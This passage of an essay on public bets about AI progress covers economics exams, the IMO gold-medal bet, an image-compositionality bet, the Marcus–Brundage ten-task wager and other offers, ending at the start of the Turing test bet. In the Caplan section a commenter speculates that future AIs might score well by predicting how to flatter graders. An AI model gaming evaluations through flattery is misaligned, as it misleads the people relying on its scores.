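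Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had seen the answers, because he had published them on his blog in January. Friends assured him that the model had no new training data, but he tested it again with an exam from a course he had never taught before. In Caplan (2023), *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, it scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. This was much better evidence, because the course had no earlier exams.

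Even so, Caplan refused to concede in March 2023. He thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, and he noted that inflation was reducing the real value of what he might have to repay. His estimate is consistent with an AI strong enough to get an A on nine exams out of ten. If the results are independent, such an AI would get at least five A's on six exams about 89% of the time, leaving Caplan an 11% chance of winning. He doesn't appear to have conceded since. In early 2025, traders on Manifold gave him a 7% chance.

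#### How much depends on the grader

Barnett had also given GPT-4 the first exam and graded it himself, trying to be as strict as Caplan. His total was 66, compared with Caplan's 73. Both are above the 60 needed for an A, but the individual marks differ more than the totals suggest.

GPT-4 wrote new answers each time, and it gave opposite answers to a true-or-false question about whether evidence of problems in the student loan market should make a selfish person more eager to stay in education. It answered "False" in Caplan's run and got 4 points out of 10, then answered "True" in Barnett's and got 10. The bet allows only one attempt per exam, so several points can depend on which answer the model happens to produce.

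The graders differed too. Both runs included similar answers about how inflation affects the minimum wage. Both said that low-skilled workers' living standards would fall while employment might rise, though the answer Barnett graded was more pessimistic about jobs in the long run. Barnett gave it 8 out of 20, while Caplan gave the other answer 17 and called it almost perfect.

Some of Caplan's readers had a more basic complaint. One question on the new exam asked whether a charitable donor should fund an experiment with a universal basic income. Caplan took off points partly because GPT-4's answer left out the point that the real purpose of such an experiment would be to convince supporters that the policy is misguided. One commenter replied that this penalized GPT-4 for disagreeing with Caplan's politics, and another wondered if future AIs would do well on tests by predicting how to flatter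 the graders. Students might also learn to do this, so the exam could still be a fair comparison with them, but it partly measures familiarity with Caplan's views.

#### The same model scores 4 out of 90

In *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, Steven Landsburg reports that he gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 nine questions from recent final exams in his second-year course at the University of Rochester. ChatGPT scored 0 out of 90 and GPT-4 scored 4.

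In one question, a monopolist sells apples and a competitive market sells pears at the same price, and a shopper who likes both equally wants to choose the one that is best for society. GPT-4 chose the pear, correctly stating that competitive markets are efficient and monopolies are not, but Landsburg's answer is the apple. A monopolist charges more than it costs to produce another apple, while a competitive price equals the cost of producing another pear, so at equal prices the apple costs less to produce.

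Landsburg also graded differently from Caplan. On Caplan's labor exam, a correct "true" or "false" earned 2 points out of 10 even if the explanation was poor, and several questions asked what a particular author had argued. Landsburg's questions were multi-step puzzles, and he gave no credit for steps that students should have known before the course. For example, he gave GPT-4 no points for correctly calculating an amusement park's profit.

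Landsburg's answer key also had problems. One question asks how many families will leave a town if its grocery stores merge into a monopoly. Landsburg answered four, but he had accidentally left out a sentence when he adapted the question for GPT-4, and he later corrected the monopoly price to $7.50. At that price, each family loses about $45 a month in value from its groceries. No family is willing to pay more than $25 for housing, so they should all leave. The correction wouldn't have made GPT-4's answer right, because that answer had the monopolist charging the competitive price. But a similar error could decide a bet that depended on a few points.

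By the spring of 2023, it was well documented that the same AI model could pass one undergraduate economics exam and fail another. Barnett looks close to winning his bet because he made it with Caplan. If he had made it with Landsburg, the same model would have left him far from winning, although either bet could have been described as a test of whether AI understands economics.

### A gold medal in mathematics

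The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives high school students six problems over two four-and-a-half-hour sessions. Each written proof earns up to seven points. In November 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about how suddenly AI would transform the world, and looked for a prediction they disagreed on.

Yudkowsky and Christiano found it surprisingly difficult to choose something to bet on. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling in four years. But if Yudkowsky was right about the end of the world, these events might not happen until shortly before it, when it would be too late to learn much from them. They eventually chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance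 that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

#### Why the stake was one bit

The two men bet credibility instead of money. Christiano measured it by how much more probability the winner had given to what happened, using a logarithm in base 2, so that each doubling counts as one bit. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

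If no AI won gold, Christiano would get

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits

or about an eighth of a bit. This is the difference between their logarithmic scores, in base 2. Yudkowsky stood to gain more because he had given a higher probability to the more surprising outcome.

Yudkowsky could have raised the stakes by naming a higher probability, and Christiano encouraged him to do so if he believed it. At 50%, he would have gained 2.6 bits from a gold medal and lost 0.9 bits without one. At 16%, each man expected to gain only about 0.05 bits by his own estimate. Christiano accepted that learning from such bets would be slow and said he would have preferred more of them.

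It's also unclear how much the bet's outcome should change an observer's trust in each man. Christiano first suggested that someone who had trusted both equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much if he won, and Christiano 1.1 times as much if he didn't. A commenter thought this was far too strong, because neither man had put much work into the question, and proposed factors of 1.05 and 1.005. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much and moved his suggestion to a footnote.

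He was more specific about how a gold medal would change his own views. It would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. The first change moves the odds from 1:3 to about 2:3, which implies that he thought the medal was about twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it wasn't. Publishing these numbers in advance made it harder for him to decide afterwards that the result didn't matter.

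#### "End of 2025" or "built before the contest"

Christiano's forecast followed the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that could win gold. Its rules required developers to release the system openly before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky thought a practical obstacle like this could make a prediction fail even though the technology existed, so he said he was predicting "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano's version required an AI built before the contest, but for more than three years nobody had to decide between the two versions.

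The difference matters because an AI trained in November 2025 could have the July problems and their published solutions in its training data, and reproducing a solution is much easier than finding one. But a system that existed in December and had missed the contest would still show that the capability existed.

A Manifold market on the bet would resolve Yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so traders had to predict how the men would interpret the result as well as how well AI would do at mathematics. On Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, one trader argued in early 2025 that a new OpenAI model should count if it could win gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them. Another thought this plainly violated the words "built before the IMO". Christiano then wrote that he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

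Before that contest he posted much more detailed rules, which Manifold displays alongside the market. They include:

- The system must be complete before the contest, including the choice of software and settings and the computers to run it on.
- It must finish each day's problems in four and a half hours.
- It can write many proofs, but it must choose one to submit for each problem.
- A company can't make a hundred full attempts and report only the successful one.
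- Only complete solutions count, with no partial credit.

He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. If a company made its attempt more than a week after the contest, he would be more suspicious that it had adjusted the system after seeing the problems.

Christiano also estimated that his probability would have been 10% instead of 8% if the wording had let companies attempt the 2025 problems at any time until the end of the year, and much higher if it had let them attempt any past Olympiad at any time. So the traders were disputing a far larger difference than the one between the two bettors' own phrases. A few days before the contest, the market stood at 45%.

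#### The 2025 result

Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2024, but they took up to three days on some problems, and people had to translate the problems into a formal language first. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that experimental language models had solved five of that year's six problems. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that its model worked under the same conditions as the students, in two 4.5-hour sessions with no tools or internet.

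The two results had different graders. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) reports that three former medalists graded OpenAI's proofs independently, agreed on every score, and gave the model 35 out of 42, enough for gold. Commenters complained that OpenAI had not taken part in the organizers' own testing of AI models, so the public had to rely on the company's account. Google DeepMind had taken part, and Willison (2025) quotes its chief executive as saying that IMO coordinators had officially graded and certified its result. Christiano's rules would probably have allowed either result, but the official grading left little to dispute about Google DeepMind's.

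Christiano confirmed that an AI had succeeded, so Yudkowsky won his bit, and the Manifold market resolved Yes. The companies announced their results within days of the contest, so the two men never had to choose between "end of 2025" and "built before the contest" as the deadline.

A similar contract on Polymarket, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, would resolve Yes if "any AI gets a gold medal" by the end of the year, but it relied on two prize organizers, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, to show that an AI had won. Late trades priced Yes at a tenth of a cent. Anyone who saw only the titles and prices of the two markets would have thought traders considered the same achievement certain on one site and almost impossible on the other.

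#### The hardest problem

Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these contests. He had to define "hardest" before seeing the problems, so he chose problem 6 by default. Problem 3 would count instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). He expected geometry and some kinds of algebra to be unusually easy for machines.

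The exception applied in 2024, when problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. Google DeepMind's systems solved problem 6, which only a handful of students managed, but they failed to solve problem 3, which was the one that counted under the rule. In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics, and neither company's model solved it. So the event Christiano gave a 4% chance did not happen in 2025, although the one he gave 8% did.

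### How much the gold medal showed

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal was weak evidence of new abilities because of the problems that happened to come up. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems, mostly between 5 and 50. He rated the 2025 problems 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. An Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but this one had five easy or medium problems and one that was exceptionally hard. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or below.

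AI systems had already solved harder problems than the five they solved in 2025. Google's Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the US national competition, and Google's specialized system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad. The 2025 result placed the new models' ability somewhere between 25 and 50, a range existing systems had already reached. Two problems rated 35 and 40 would have been much more informative.

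Epoch AI reached the same conclusion from the solutions themselves. Most of the five problems could be solved by trying the obvious approach and continuing carefully. The easiest has a short geometric solution that a person can see in a picture, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra to make the same step. The sixth problem required creativity and a long argument, and the models didn't even find the right numerical answer.

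Christiano may still have been right to plan a large update. Epoch AI was asking what people who had closely followed the previous year's progress learned in July 2025. Christiano wrote down his planned update in early 2022, when the best systems were far from this level, and much of it should have happened gradually as the models improved. The market was still at 45% just before the contest, but some of that uncertainty was about how hard the problems would be and how strictly the men would apply the rules.

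In his account of the forecast, Christiano also separates his misjudgment of the contest from his misjudgment of AI progress. In 2021, he first thought that gold by 2025 was completely out of reach. He raised his estimate within a week, after looking at past problems and the scores needed for a medal, although AI had not changed. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of a task he knew well, having competed in the Olympiad himself. But he also wrote that public progress in AI mathematics since then had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, so misjudging the contest was not the only reason he lost. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei of OpenAI, who was closer to the work, recalls that when he joined the company he also thought gold in 2025 was really unlikely.

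Barnett and Christiano both lost partly because they hadn't looked closely enough at their tests when they first judged them. An hour of reading sample problems may help a bettor more than another hour of thinking about AI in general. But knowing the test well isn't always enough, since Caplan knew his exam better than anyone and was still wrong.

The tests that are easiest to bet on may also be the ones that AI passes first, because a benchmark with an answer key gives bettors a clear result and developers a score to improve. Of the seven milestones in Barnett's table, he still defended only the dishwashing robot. It had no standard test, so he and Besiroglu had to write one, with rules about video evidence, breakages and how long people take to unload a dishwasher. If this pattern is common, people who infer progress on novels and weddings from quickly settled bets will tend to expect it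 too soon.

The Olympiad is a partial exception, because it doesn't have a simple answer key. The 2025 models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, which a computer can't check automatically. Epoch AI considers the models' reliability the real achievement. Each model could submit only one proof per problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. This suggests that AI can learn to meet standards that only people can check. But mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid, and the graders of OpenAI's proofs were unanimous on every one. Readers seldom agree that much about fiction, and people also disagreed about a picture of a fox wearing lipstick.

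## Bets settled by judging the work: image prompts and ten hard tasks

One bet about image generators included a prompt for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. In June 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw impressive pictures, but it often attached details to the wrong object, so the lipstick might end up on the astronaut. It lacked what researchers call compositionality, the ability to combine parts in the way a prompt specifies.

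In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalls the argument that followed. He expected slightly better language models to solve most of the problem within months. A commenter called Vitor thought the failures showed that the system had no internal model of the world. Vitor called a true solution "AI-complete", meaning roughly as hard as building a fully general AI, and offered to bet on it.

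They agreed to test the best image model available on June 1, 2025, with Alexander choosing the model. It would have to draw these scenes:

1. In stained glass, a woman in a library has a raven on her shoulder, and the raven has a key in its mouth.
2. In an oil painting, a man in a factory looks at a cat wearing a top hat.
3. In digital art, a child rides through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail.
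4. In a 3D render, an astronaut in space holds a fox wearing lipstick.
5. In pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holds a red basketball.

The model would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if at least one picture was "correct in every particular" for at least three of the five prompts. Otherwise he would pay Vitor $100. If they disagreed, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would decide.

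Allowing ten pictures per prompt made the test much easier than it sounds. A model that drew each scene correctly only one time in ten would have a 65% chance of passing a given prompt. If the prompts were independent, it would have a 77% chance of passing at least three.

### Three years of judging

DALL-E 2 scored 0 out of 5 when the bet began. Alexander considered passing one picture of the farmer, but the farmer was standing in front of the cathedral instead of inside it.

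Three months later, Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He had persuaded Google to run the prompts on Imagen, which the public couldn't yet use, and he thought it had passed the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Imagen wouldn't generate people, so he had replaced them with robots in the prompts. Little except a small hat identified the robot farmer as a farmer, but Alexander passed it anyway because he thought the substitution had made the prompt harder.

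His readers objected, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI offered a second opinion. The company, which pays people to rate the output of AI systems, asked ten of its raters whether each picture matched its prompt. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat, and seven accepted two others. The raters split five to five on the best llama. None of them thought any of the robots looked like a farmer or accepted a picture of the fox or the raven. Surge concluded that Imagen had passed one prompt, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

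The bet had no rule for how many raters had to agree. If a majority was enough, Imagen passed only the cat prompt. If a tie also counted, it passed two, and if the raters had to be unanimous, it passed none. Alexander needed three, so he would have lost under any of these rules.

The arguments were about small details. Some raters thought the round object on the llama's rear was a globe, and others weren't sure whether it was attached to the llama or in the robot's hand. Most of the basketballs looked orange. The raters saw no lipstick on the fox, though Surge acknowledged that Alexander might have sharper copies in which it was easier to see.

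Surge also showed raters the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. This can give a different result from checking the same picture against its prompt, because people describing a picture leave out details that they would accept if someone pointed them out. Nobody mentioned lipstick or a bell on a tail, which seems to support the stricter verdict, but nobody guessed that the cat was in a factory either, and Surge passed that prompt.

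A third method made Imagen look only slightly better than the older DALL-E 2. Twenty raters compared the two models without knowing which was which. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two, including the fox prompt, because a few of DALL-E 2's foxes did wear lipstick. One of the three prompts Imagen won was the cat prompt, which is ambiguous about whether the cat or its observer wears the hat.

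In January 2024 Surge AI tested two newer models, with five raters and ten pictures per prompt. All 50 of Midjourney's pictures failed. DALL-E 3 drew the cat correctly nine times and the farmer twice, so it passed two prompts, one short of what Alexander needed. It failed all 30 attempts at the other three. If it had drawn those scenes correctly as often as it drew the farmer, it would have failed all 30 only about one time in 800, so some combinations were probably much harder for the model than others.

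Two of the foxes came close to matching the prompt. One wore lipstick but seemed to float beside the astronaut. The astronaut was clearly holding the other, but people who described the picture without seeing the prompt thought the red patch at its mouth was a cherry or a tongue. Traders who had bet that Alexander would win that year were furious with Chen.

In late 2024, a LessWrong post, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, scored Google's newer model at 4 out of 5, failing it only on the raven. Alexander, this time the stricter judge, reviewed a set of its pictures from December and gave it only 3 out of 5, because he couldn't see lipstick on the fox. He couldn't reach Chen to settle the bet, so he let it run to its deadline.

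On June 1, 2025, a reader ran the prompts through ChatGPT 4o, which drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. He accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, and people allow for the color of the light when they judge the color of an object.

| Date | Model | Judge | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
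| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Ten Surge raters | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Five Surge raters | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Alexander and Gwern | 5 |

If the bet had been about when an AI would first pass three prompts, the answer could have been September 2022, December 2024 or June 2025, depending on the judge. Because the bet had a fixed deadline and the last model passed easily, the choice of judge hardly mattered. If that model had still been struggling with the lipstick in June 2025, Gwern would have found the bet much harder to judge.

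Vitor conceded but complained about how Alexander had behaved. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander accepted the criticism and apologized. He had adjusted the terms to suit the models' limits, claimed victory and then withdrawn the claim, all without consulting Vitor. Substituting robots for people didn't affect the result, because ChatGPT 4o could draw people. But if Alexander had stood by his claim in 2022, the result might have depended on that substitution, which he had made alone.

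### Whether five prompts measure compositionality

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had argued for years that such systems struggle with compositionality, accepted that Alexander had won but disputed his conclusion. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus argued that Alexander had proved only that AI could draw five particular scenes, but had written as if he had proved that AI had mastered compositionality.

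Marcus thought five prompts were too few to support the larger claim. They had also been public for three years, so a company could have trained its model on them, or on pictures made to fix that kind of error, without giving it a general ability to follow complicated instructions.

He then tried new prompts. One specified five characters in a row on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. ChatGPT 4o failed on four consecutive attempts. In the first picture, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had one wheel. Marcus wrote that he found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour.

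In the post announcing his win, Alexander also reported a prompt that ChatGPT 4o couldn't get quite right. It described a fox wearing lipstick, holding a red basketball under its arm and reading a newspaper with a particular headline, while a raven on its shoulder held a key in its mouth. He conceded that a smart person can follow an arbitrarily complicated prompt, and wondered whether this meant that people understand and AI only matches patterns.

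He answered that the difference is one of degree. He argued that AI systems learn shallow patterns first and then deeper ones, and that what we call real understanding is matching patterns as deep as the ones people can match. He compared the long prompt to an instruction that someone hears once and has to remember. People also lose track of such instructions when they are long enough. He expected the problem to go away once AI could draw part of a picture, check it against the prompt and continue, but he admitted that he couldn't prove it.

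In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander also replied to the worry about training data by pointing out that ChatGPT 4o succeeded on other prompts of about the same difficulty. Marcus himself had found one of these, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. If the model had only memorized the five famous scenes, it should have failed on equally complicated new ones. These successes are good evidence against the idea that the model memorized the exact prompts, but weaker evidence against Marcus's broader suspicion, because special training on similar scenes could also help with the nightclub prompt.

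The failures Marcus found are also hard to interpret. He was looking for prompts that would fail, so finding half a dozen in an hour doesn't show how often the model fails on prompts not chosen for that purpose. Several of his examples required familiar things to have the wrong number of parts. A model trained on millions of images of two-armed people may draw a second arm by default, even if it can identify who is carrying the donkey. Marcus reasonably counts mistakes about parts and wholes as failures of compositionality, but the bet hardly tested for them.

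Together, the two sets of examples suggest that by mid-2025 a leading model could reliably combine three or four ordinary objects, which the 2022 models could not, but still failed on longer or stranger combinations. Both men could accept this, so a better test of their disagreement would use many new, randomly generated scenes with two objects, then three, then four and so on, and record how often each new model succeeded with each number of objects. If Alexander is right, the point at which models fail should keep moving towards the point at which people do, while if Marcus is right, gains on familiar kinds of scene shouldn't carry over to unfamiliar ones.

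Alexander was more careful in 2022 than in 2025. When he first claimed victory, he wrote that he didn't want to say Imagen had fully mastered compositionality. Replying to Marcus in *Open Thread 242* that month, he said he claimed only "some evidence" that ordinary progress was enough to improve it. His 2025 post opened by describing the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality".

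The result counts more heavily against Vitor. He predicted that a true solution would require something close to general AI, and accepted the five prompts as a test of that prediction. He could still say that the prompts turned out to be a poor test, but he couldn't say that Alexander chose them after seeing what the models could do.

### Ten tasks and a panel of judges

Marcus already had his own bet by then. On December 30, 2024, he and Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, published its terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which lists ten tasks. If AI systems can perform at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

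Brundage's break-even probability is 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%. If the ten tasks were independent and equally likely to be achieved, he would need to give each one about an 89% chance to reach 91% overall. Marcus's break-even probability is about 9%, though he is surely more confident than that. According to the terms, the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence but should not be used to infer Marcus's beliefs.

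Both men have also promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the result affects only which charities get the money. The odds are therefore a weaker guide to Brundage's confidence than they seem.

Outside forecasters were much less confident in Brundage. In January 2025, the 54 people who had answered the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. At that probability, his expected loss was about $16,000.

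A panel that both men accept will decide the result. The judges can consult anyone and take months to decide. They are supposed to judge what was technically feasible at a modest cost, with a suggested budget of a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A task can therefore count even if nobody has tried it with an AI, but the judges may then have to forecast the result of an experiment unless somebody pays for them to run it.

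The table lists the tasks roughly from the easiest to test to the hardest.

| Task | What judges can check directly | What they have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that software can verify | Whether the software accepts the proof | Whether the formal version states the same theorem |
| Learn almost any new video game in minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Progress and solved puzzles | Which games are a fair sample |
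| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Whether every cited case exists | Whether the argument is persuasive |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Whether the program passes its tests | Whether untested bugs remain, and what counts as a bug |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Facts of the plot | Whether answers about motives are good, and how many errors "reliably" allows |
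| Follow a new film, summarize it without spoilers and know when to laugh | Facts of the plot | Whether a joke was funny |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality | Facts and sources | Whether the writing is engaging |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | How much people helped | Whether the work is good enough |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction | How much people helped | Whether the work is good enough |
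| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber discoveries | Whether the result is correct | Whether it will change its field |

The proof task became easier to test after the mathematician Daniel Litt criticized its original wording, which covered arbitrary proofs. Under the amended version, the AI has to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all of which build on results that are in existing formal libraries or take little extra reading to reach. It has to succeed on all 20, so a system that succeeded on 95% of such papers would pass only 36% of the time.

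#### Progress by late 2026

At the start of 2025, Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of dated forecasts. After the year ended, he wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that no system had solved more than four, "or maybe any". Even though he had helped write the tasks, he left open any number from zero to four. A panel with the same doubts about a few more tasks could decide the bet either way.

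The strongest evidence for Brundage comes from mathematics. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its Astra model solved ten open problems. OpenAI published certificates in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof, so other people can check the results. This is relevant to the proof task because a person or a program had to put the arguments into Lean. But OpenAI could choose which of its own results to publish this way, while the bet requires success on 20 papers that other people wrote.

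Reading comprehension looked like a fairly safe task for Brundage even when the bet began. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030. They gave the proof task 90%. These questions had a later deadline than the bet, and the people resolving them might accept answers that Marcus's judges would reject. Still, the forecasters probably rated Brundage's chances low more because of the other tasks than these two. The film task requires similar answers about plot and motive, but it also requires a sense of humor and the tact to leave out spoilers, so an AI that succeeds with novels could still fail it.

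The obituary, legal and programming tasks depend mainly on reliability. At the end of 2025, Marcus wrote that GPT-5 still invented facts and that AI agents, which carry out multi-step jobs, were still unreliable. If he is right, one fabricated court case could make an otherwise excellent brief fail. But he was describing the models of 2025, and he has a stake in the answer.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also has a stake and was far more positive in 2026. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him saying new models had gone from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%. He didn't say which tasks, or how often the models made mistakes. A system could do 80% of a programmer's work and still be unable to write 10,000 lines of bug-free code, which many professional programmers couldn't promise either.

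*Hurtling through 2026*, a review of AI progress, offers some evidence on games and long fiction. Its author asked two AI models to help check earlier predictions, including one that an AI would turn a one-paragraph prompt into a text adventure with ten hours of play, as good as an acclaimed existing one. Both models agreed that this had clearly not happened yet. Writing a game is a different skill from learning to play one, so the result is weak evidence about the video-game task. It is more relevant to books and screenplays, which also have to hold an audience for hours, although it depends on the author's taste and the opinions of two AI models. The experiment in which readers preferred AI writing to human writing tested short passages, not whole books.

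Brundage can win only if AI systems can do at least one of the book, screenplay and discovery tasks, even if they can do all the others. The wording of those three tasks will also be the hardest for the judges to apply.

### What "caliber" means

The word "caliber" means that a book can count without being eligible for a Pulitzer, which matters because some prizes exclude machine-written books.

In exchange, the judges lose the only simple way to check the answer. A Pulitzer winner is a book that one jury and board preferred to its competitors in one year, and a different jury might have preferred another. The judges have to decide whether an AI's novel is as good as a Pulitzer winner, and they could compare it with the best winner of the past fifty years, an average one or the weakest. The same novel could win or lose the bet for Brundage depending on which standard they chose.

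Critics might also judge the novel differently if they knew an AI wrote it. The panel could ask them to read it among human novels without saying who wrote each one, but critics recognize books that have already been published and reviewed, so the human novels would have to be new. The task requires non-fiction as well as fiction, which raises different problems. An AI can write about published sources, but many good non-fiction books rely on interviews or private archives, and it isn't obvious how much a person can help the AI with those before the person is doing the reporting.

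A million dollars of computing would pay for many drafts, so the judges would have to decide whether "little or no human involvement" allows a human editor to pick the best one. They might prefer to let the AI choose, but then they would be testing its taste as well as its writing.

The main difficulty with judging whether a discovery is "Nobel-caliber" is that it takes time. Nobel committees often wait decades to see whether a discovery holds up and how much other scientists build on it. A discovery is "paradigm-shifting" if it changes how a field works, which can hardly happen in the few months between the end of 2027 and the panel's decision. The judges could instead ask experts to predict a discovery's influence, but the bet would then be settled by another forecast.

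In mathematics, an expert can judge the quality of a proof without waiting decades. According to MINT Research, the mathematician Timothy Gowers said he would recommend an AI proof from May 2026 to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. The proof concerned a geometric question known as the unit distance problem. But many papers in leading journals don't change their field, and a Lean certificate can only confirm that a proof is correct. To count the result under the discovery task, the judges would also have to find out who chose the problem, how much people guided the work, and whether "Nobel-caliber" covers mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize.

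One reader of the bet thought these tasks were too hard to be a fair test of AGI, because hardly any people can do them. The terms describe four of the ten tasks as at the limits of the most capable humans. If AI performs seven tasks but fails the three "caliber" ones, Marcus will win, although many people might reasonably call such a system generally intelligent.

### Offers that nobody accepted

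Marcus took some of the ten tasks from an earlier offer to Elon Musk. In 2022 Musk wrote on Twitter that AGI would probably arrive by 2029, and Marcus drafted a $100,000 bet against it. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) describes how others then raised the pool to $500,000. For Musk to win, an AI would have to do at least three of five things: explain a film, explain a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and convert mathematical proofs. A website that hosts long-term bets offered to list the bet, but Musk didn't reply.

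In 2024 Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. After an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million, Marcus invited Musk to bet on that forecast too, in the open letter *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk didn't take that bet either. The letter lists no tasks or judges, so the two men would still have had to agree on what "smarter" meant. *2025 in AI predictions* later graded Musk's forecast "mostly false", but added that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to evaluate, so the two men would probably have disputed the result if they had bet on it.

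Wadhwa and Marcus thought Musk should take the first bet if he believed what he said, and otherwise admit that his forecasts were off-the-cuff hunches. His silence shows that he wasn't willing to defend the forecast on the clear terms he was offered, but it is much weaker evidence that he didn't believe the forecast.

Wadhwa and Marcus acknowledged that half a million dollars meant nothing to him. He had little to gain from winning, losing would have embarrassed him, and accepting would have given a critic publicity either way. He may also have disliked the tasks. Suppose he thought AGI had a 60% chance of arriving by 2029 and, if it arrived, an 80% chance of passing this test in time. If nothing short of AGI could pass, his chance of winning would be 48%, and he should have refused an even bet while still believing that AGI was likely.

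At the end of his criticism of Alexander, Marcus proposed another bet, predicting that failures of compositionality would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Alexander answered the criticism in *Open Thread 390* but didn't mention the offer. The prediction would be hard to settle, because Marcus has spent years looking for such failures and may find them easily when most people can't. Marcus and Alexander would first have to agree on who searches and for how long.

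Another sceptic tried to avoid judges altogether. In February 2026, deBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, challenged Alexander to bet on the economy instead of on AI's abilities. Freddie deBoer, an essayist, chose economic statistics because they are more or less objective, while people can keep redefining "AGI", as he explains in a passage that Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes. zeshen, in *zeshen's Shortform*, lists some of the terms. For deBoer to win, every one of his conditions has to hold on February 14, 2029. They include:

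- US unemployment is no higher than 18%.
- At least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are working or looking for work.
- Real GDP is no more than 30% below or 35% above its February 2026 level.
- No occupational category in the official statistics has lost half its jobs.

Most of these limits are so wide that AI could do a great deal without breaking them. zeshen would take deBoer's side on all but the last, noting that some job categories are small enough to lose half their jobs fairly easily. DeBoer could therefore lose because one minor occupation collapsed, even if the rest of the economy stayed as normal as he predicted. Traders in Manifold's market *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, which assumes Alexander accepted the original terms, have put deBoer's chances at 61%.

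Alexander could turn this bet down and still expect AI to write excellent novels by 2029, or expect the economic upheaval to come a few years later. A counteroffer would be more informative than a refusal. If he asked for a 2032 deadline, readers would learn that he disagreed about the date, and if he asked for better odds, they could put a rough bound on his probability.

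## The 2029 Turing test bet and experiments on judges

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet $20,000 on whether a machine would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. Kurzweil bet that one would. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet, and the money goes to a charity the winner chooses.

Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with people and a computer, and the computer passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. Turing left most of the details open. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that the five minutes of questioning mentioned in his paper were part of a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not a rule of the test. Kapor and Kurzweil therefore had to write their own rules, which Kurzweil recalls took months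 of discussion.

### What the rules require

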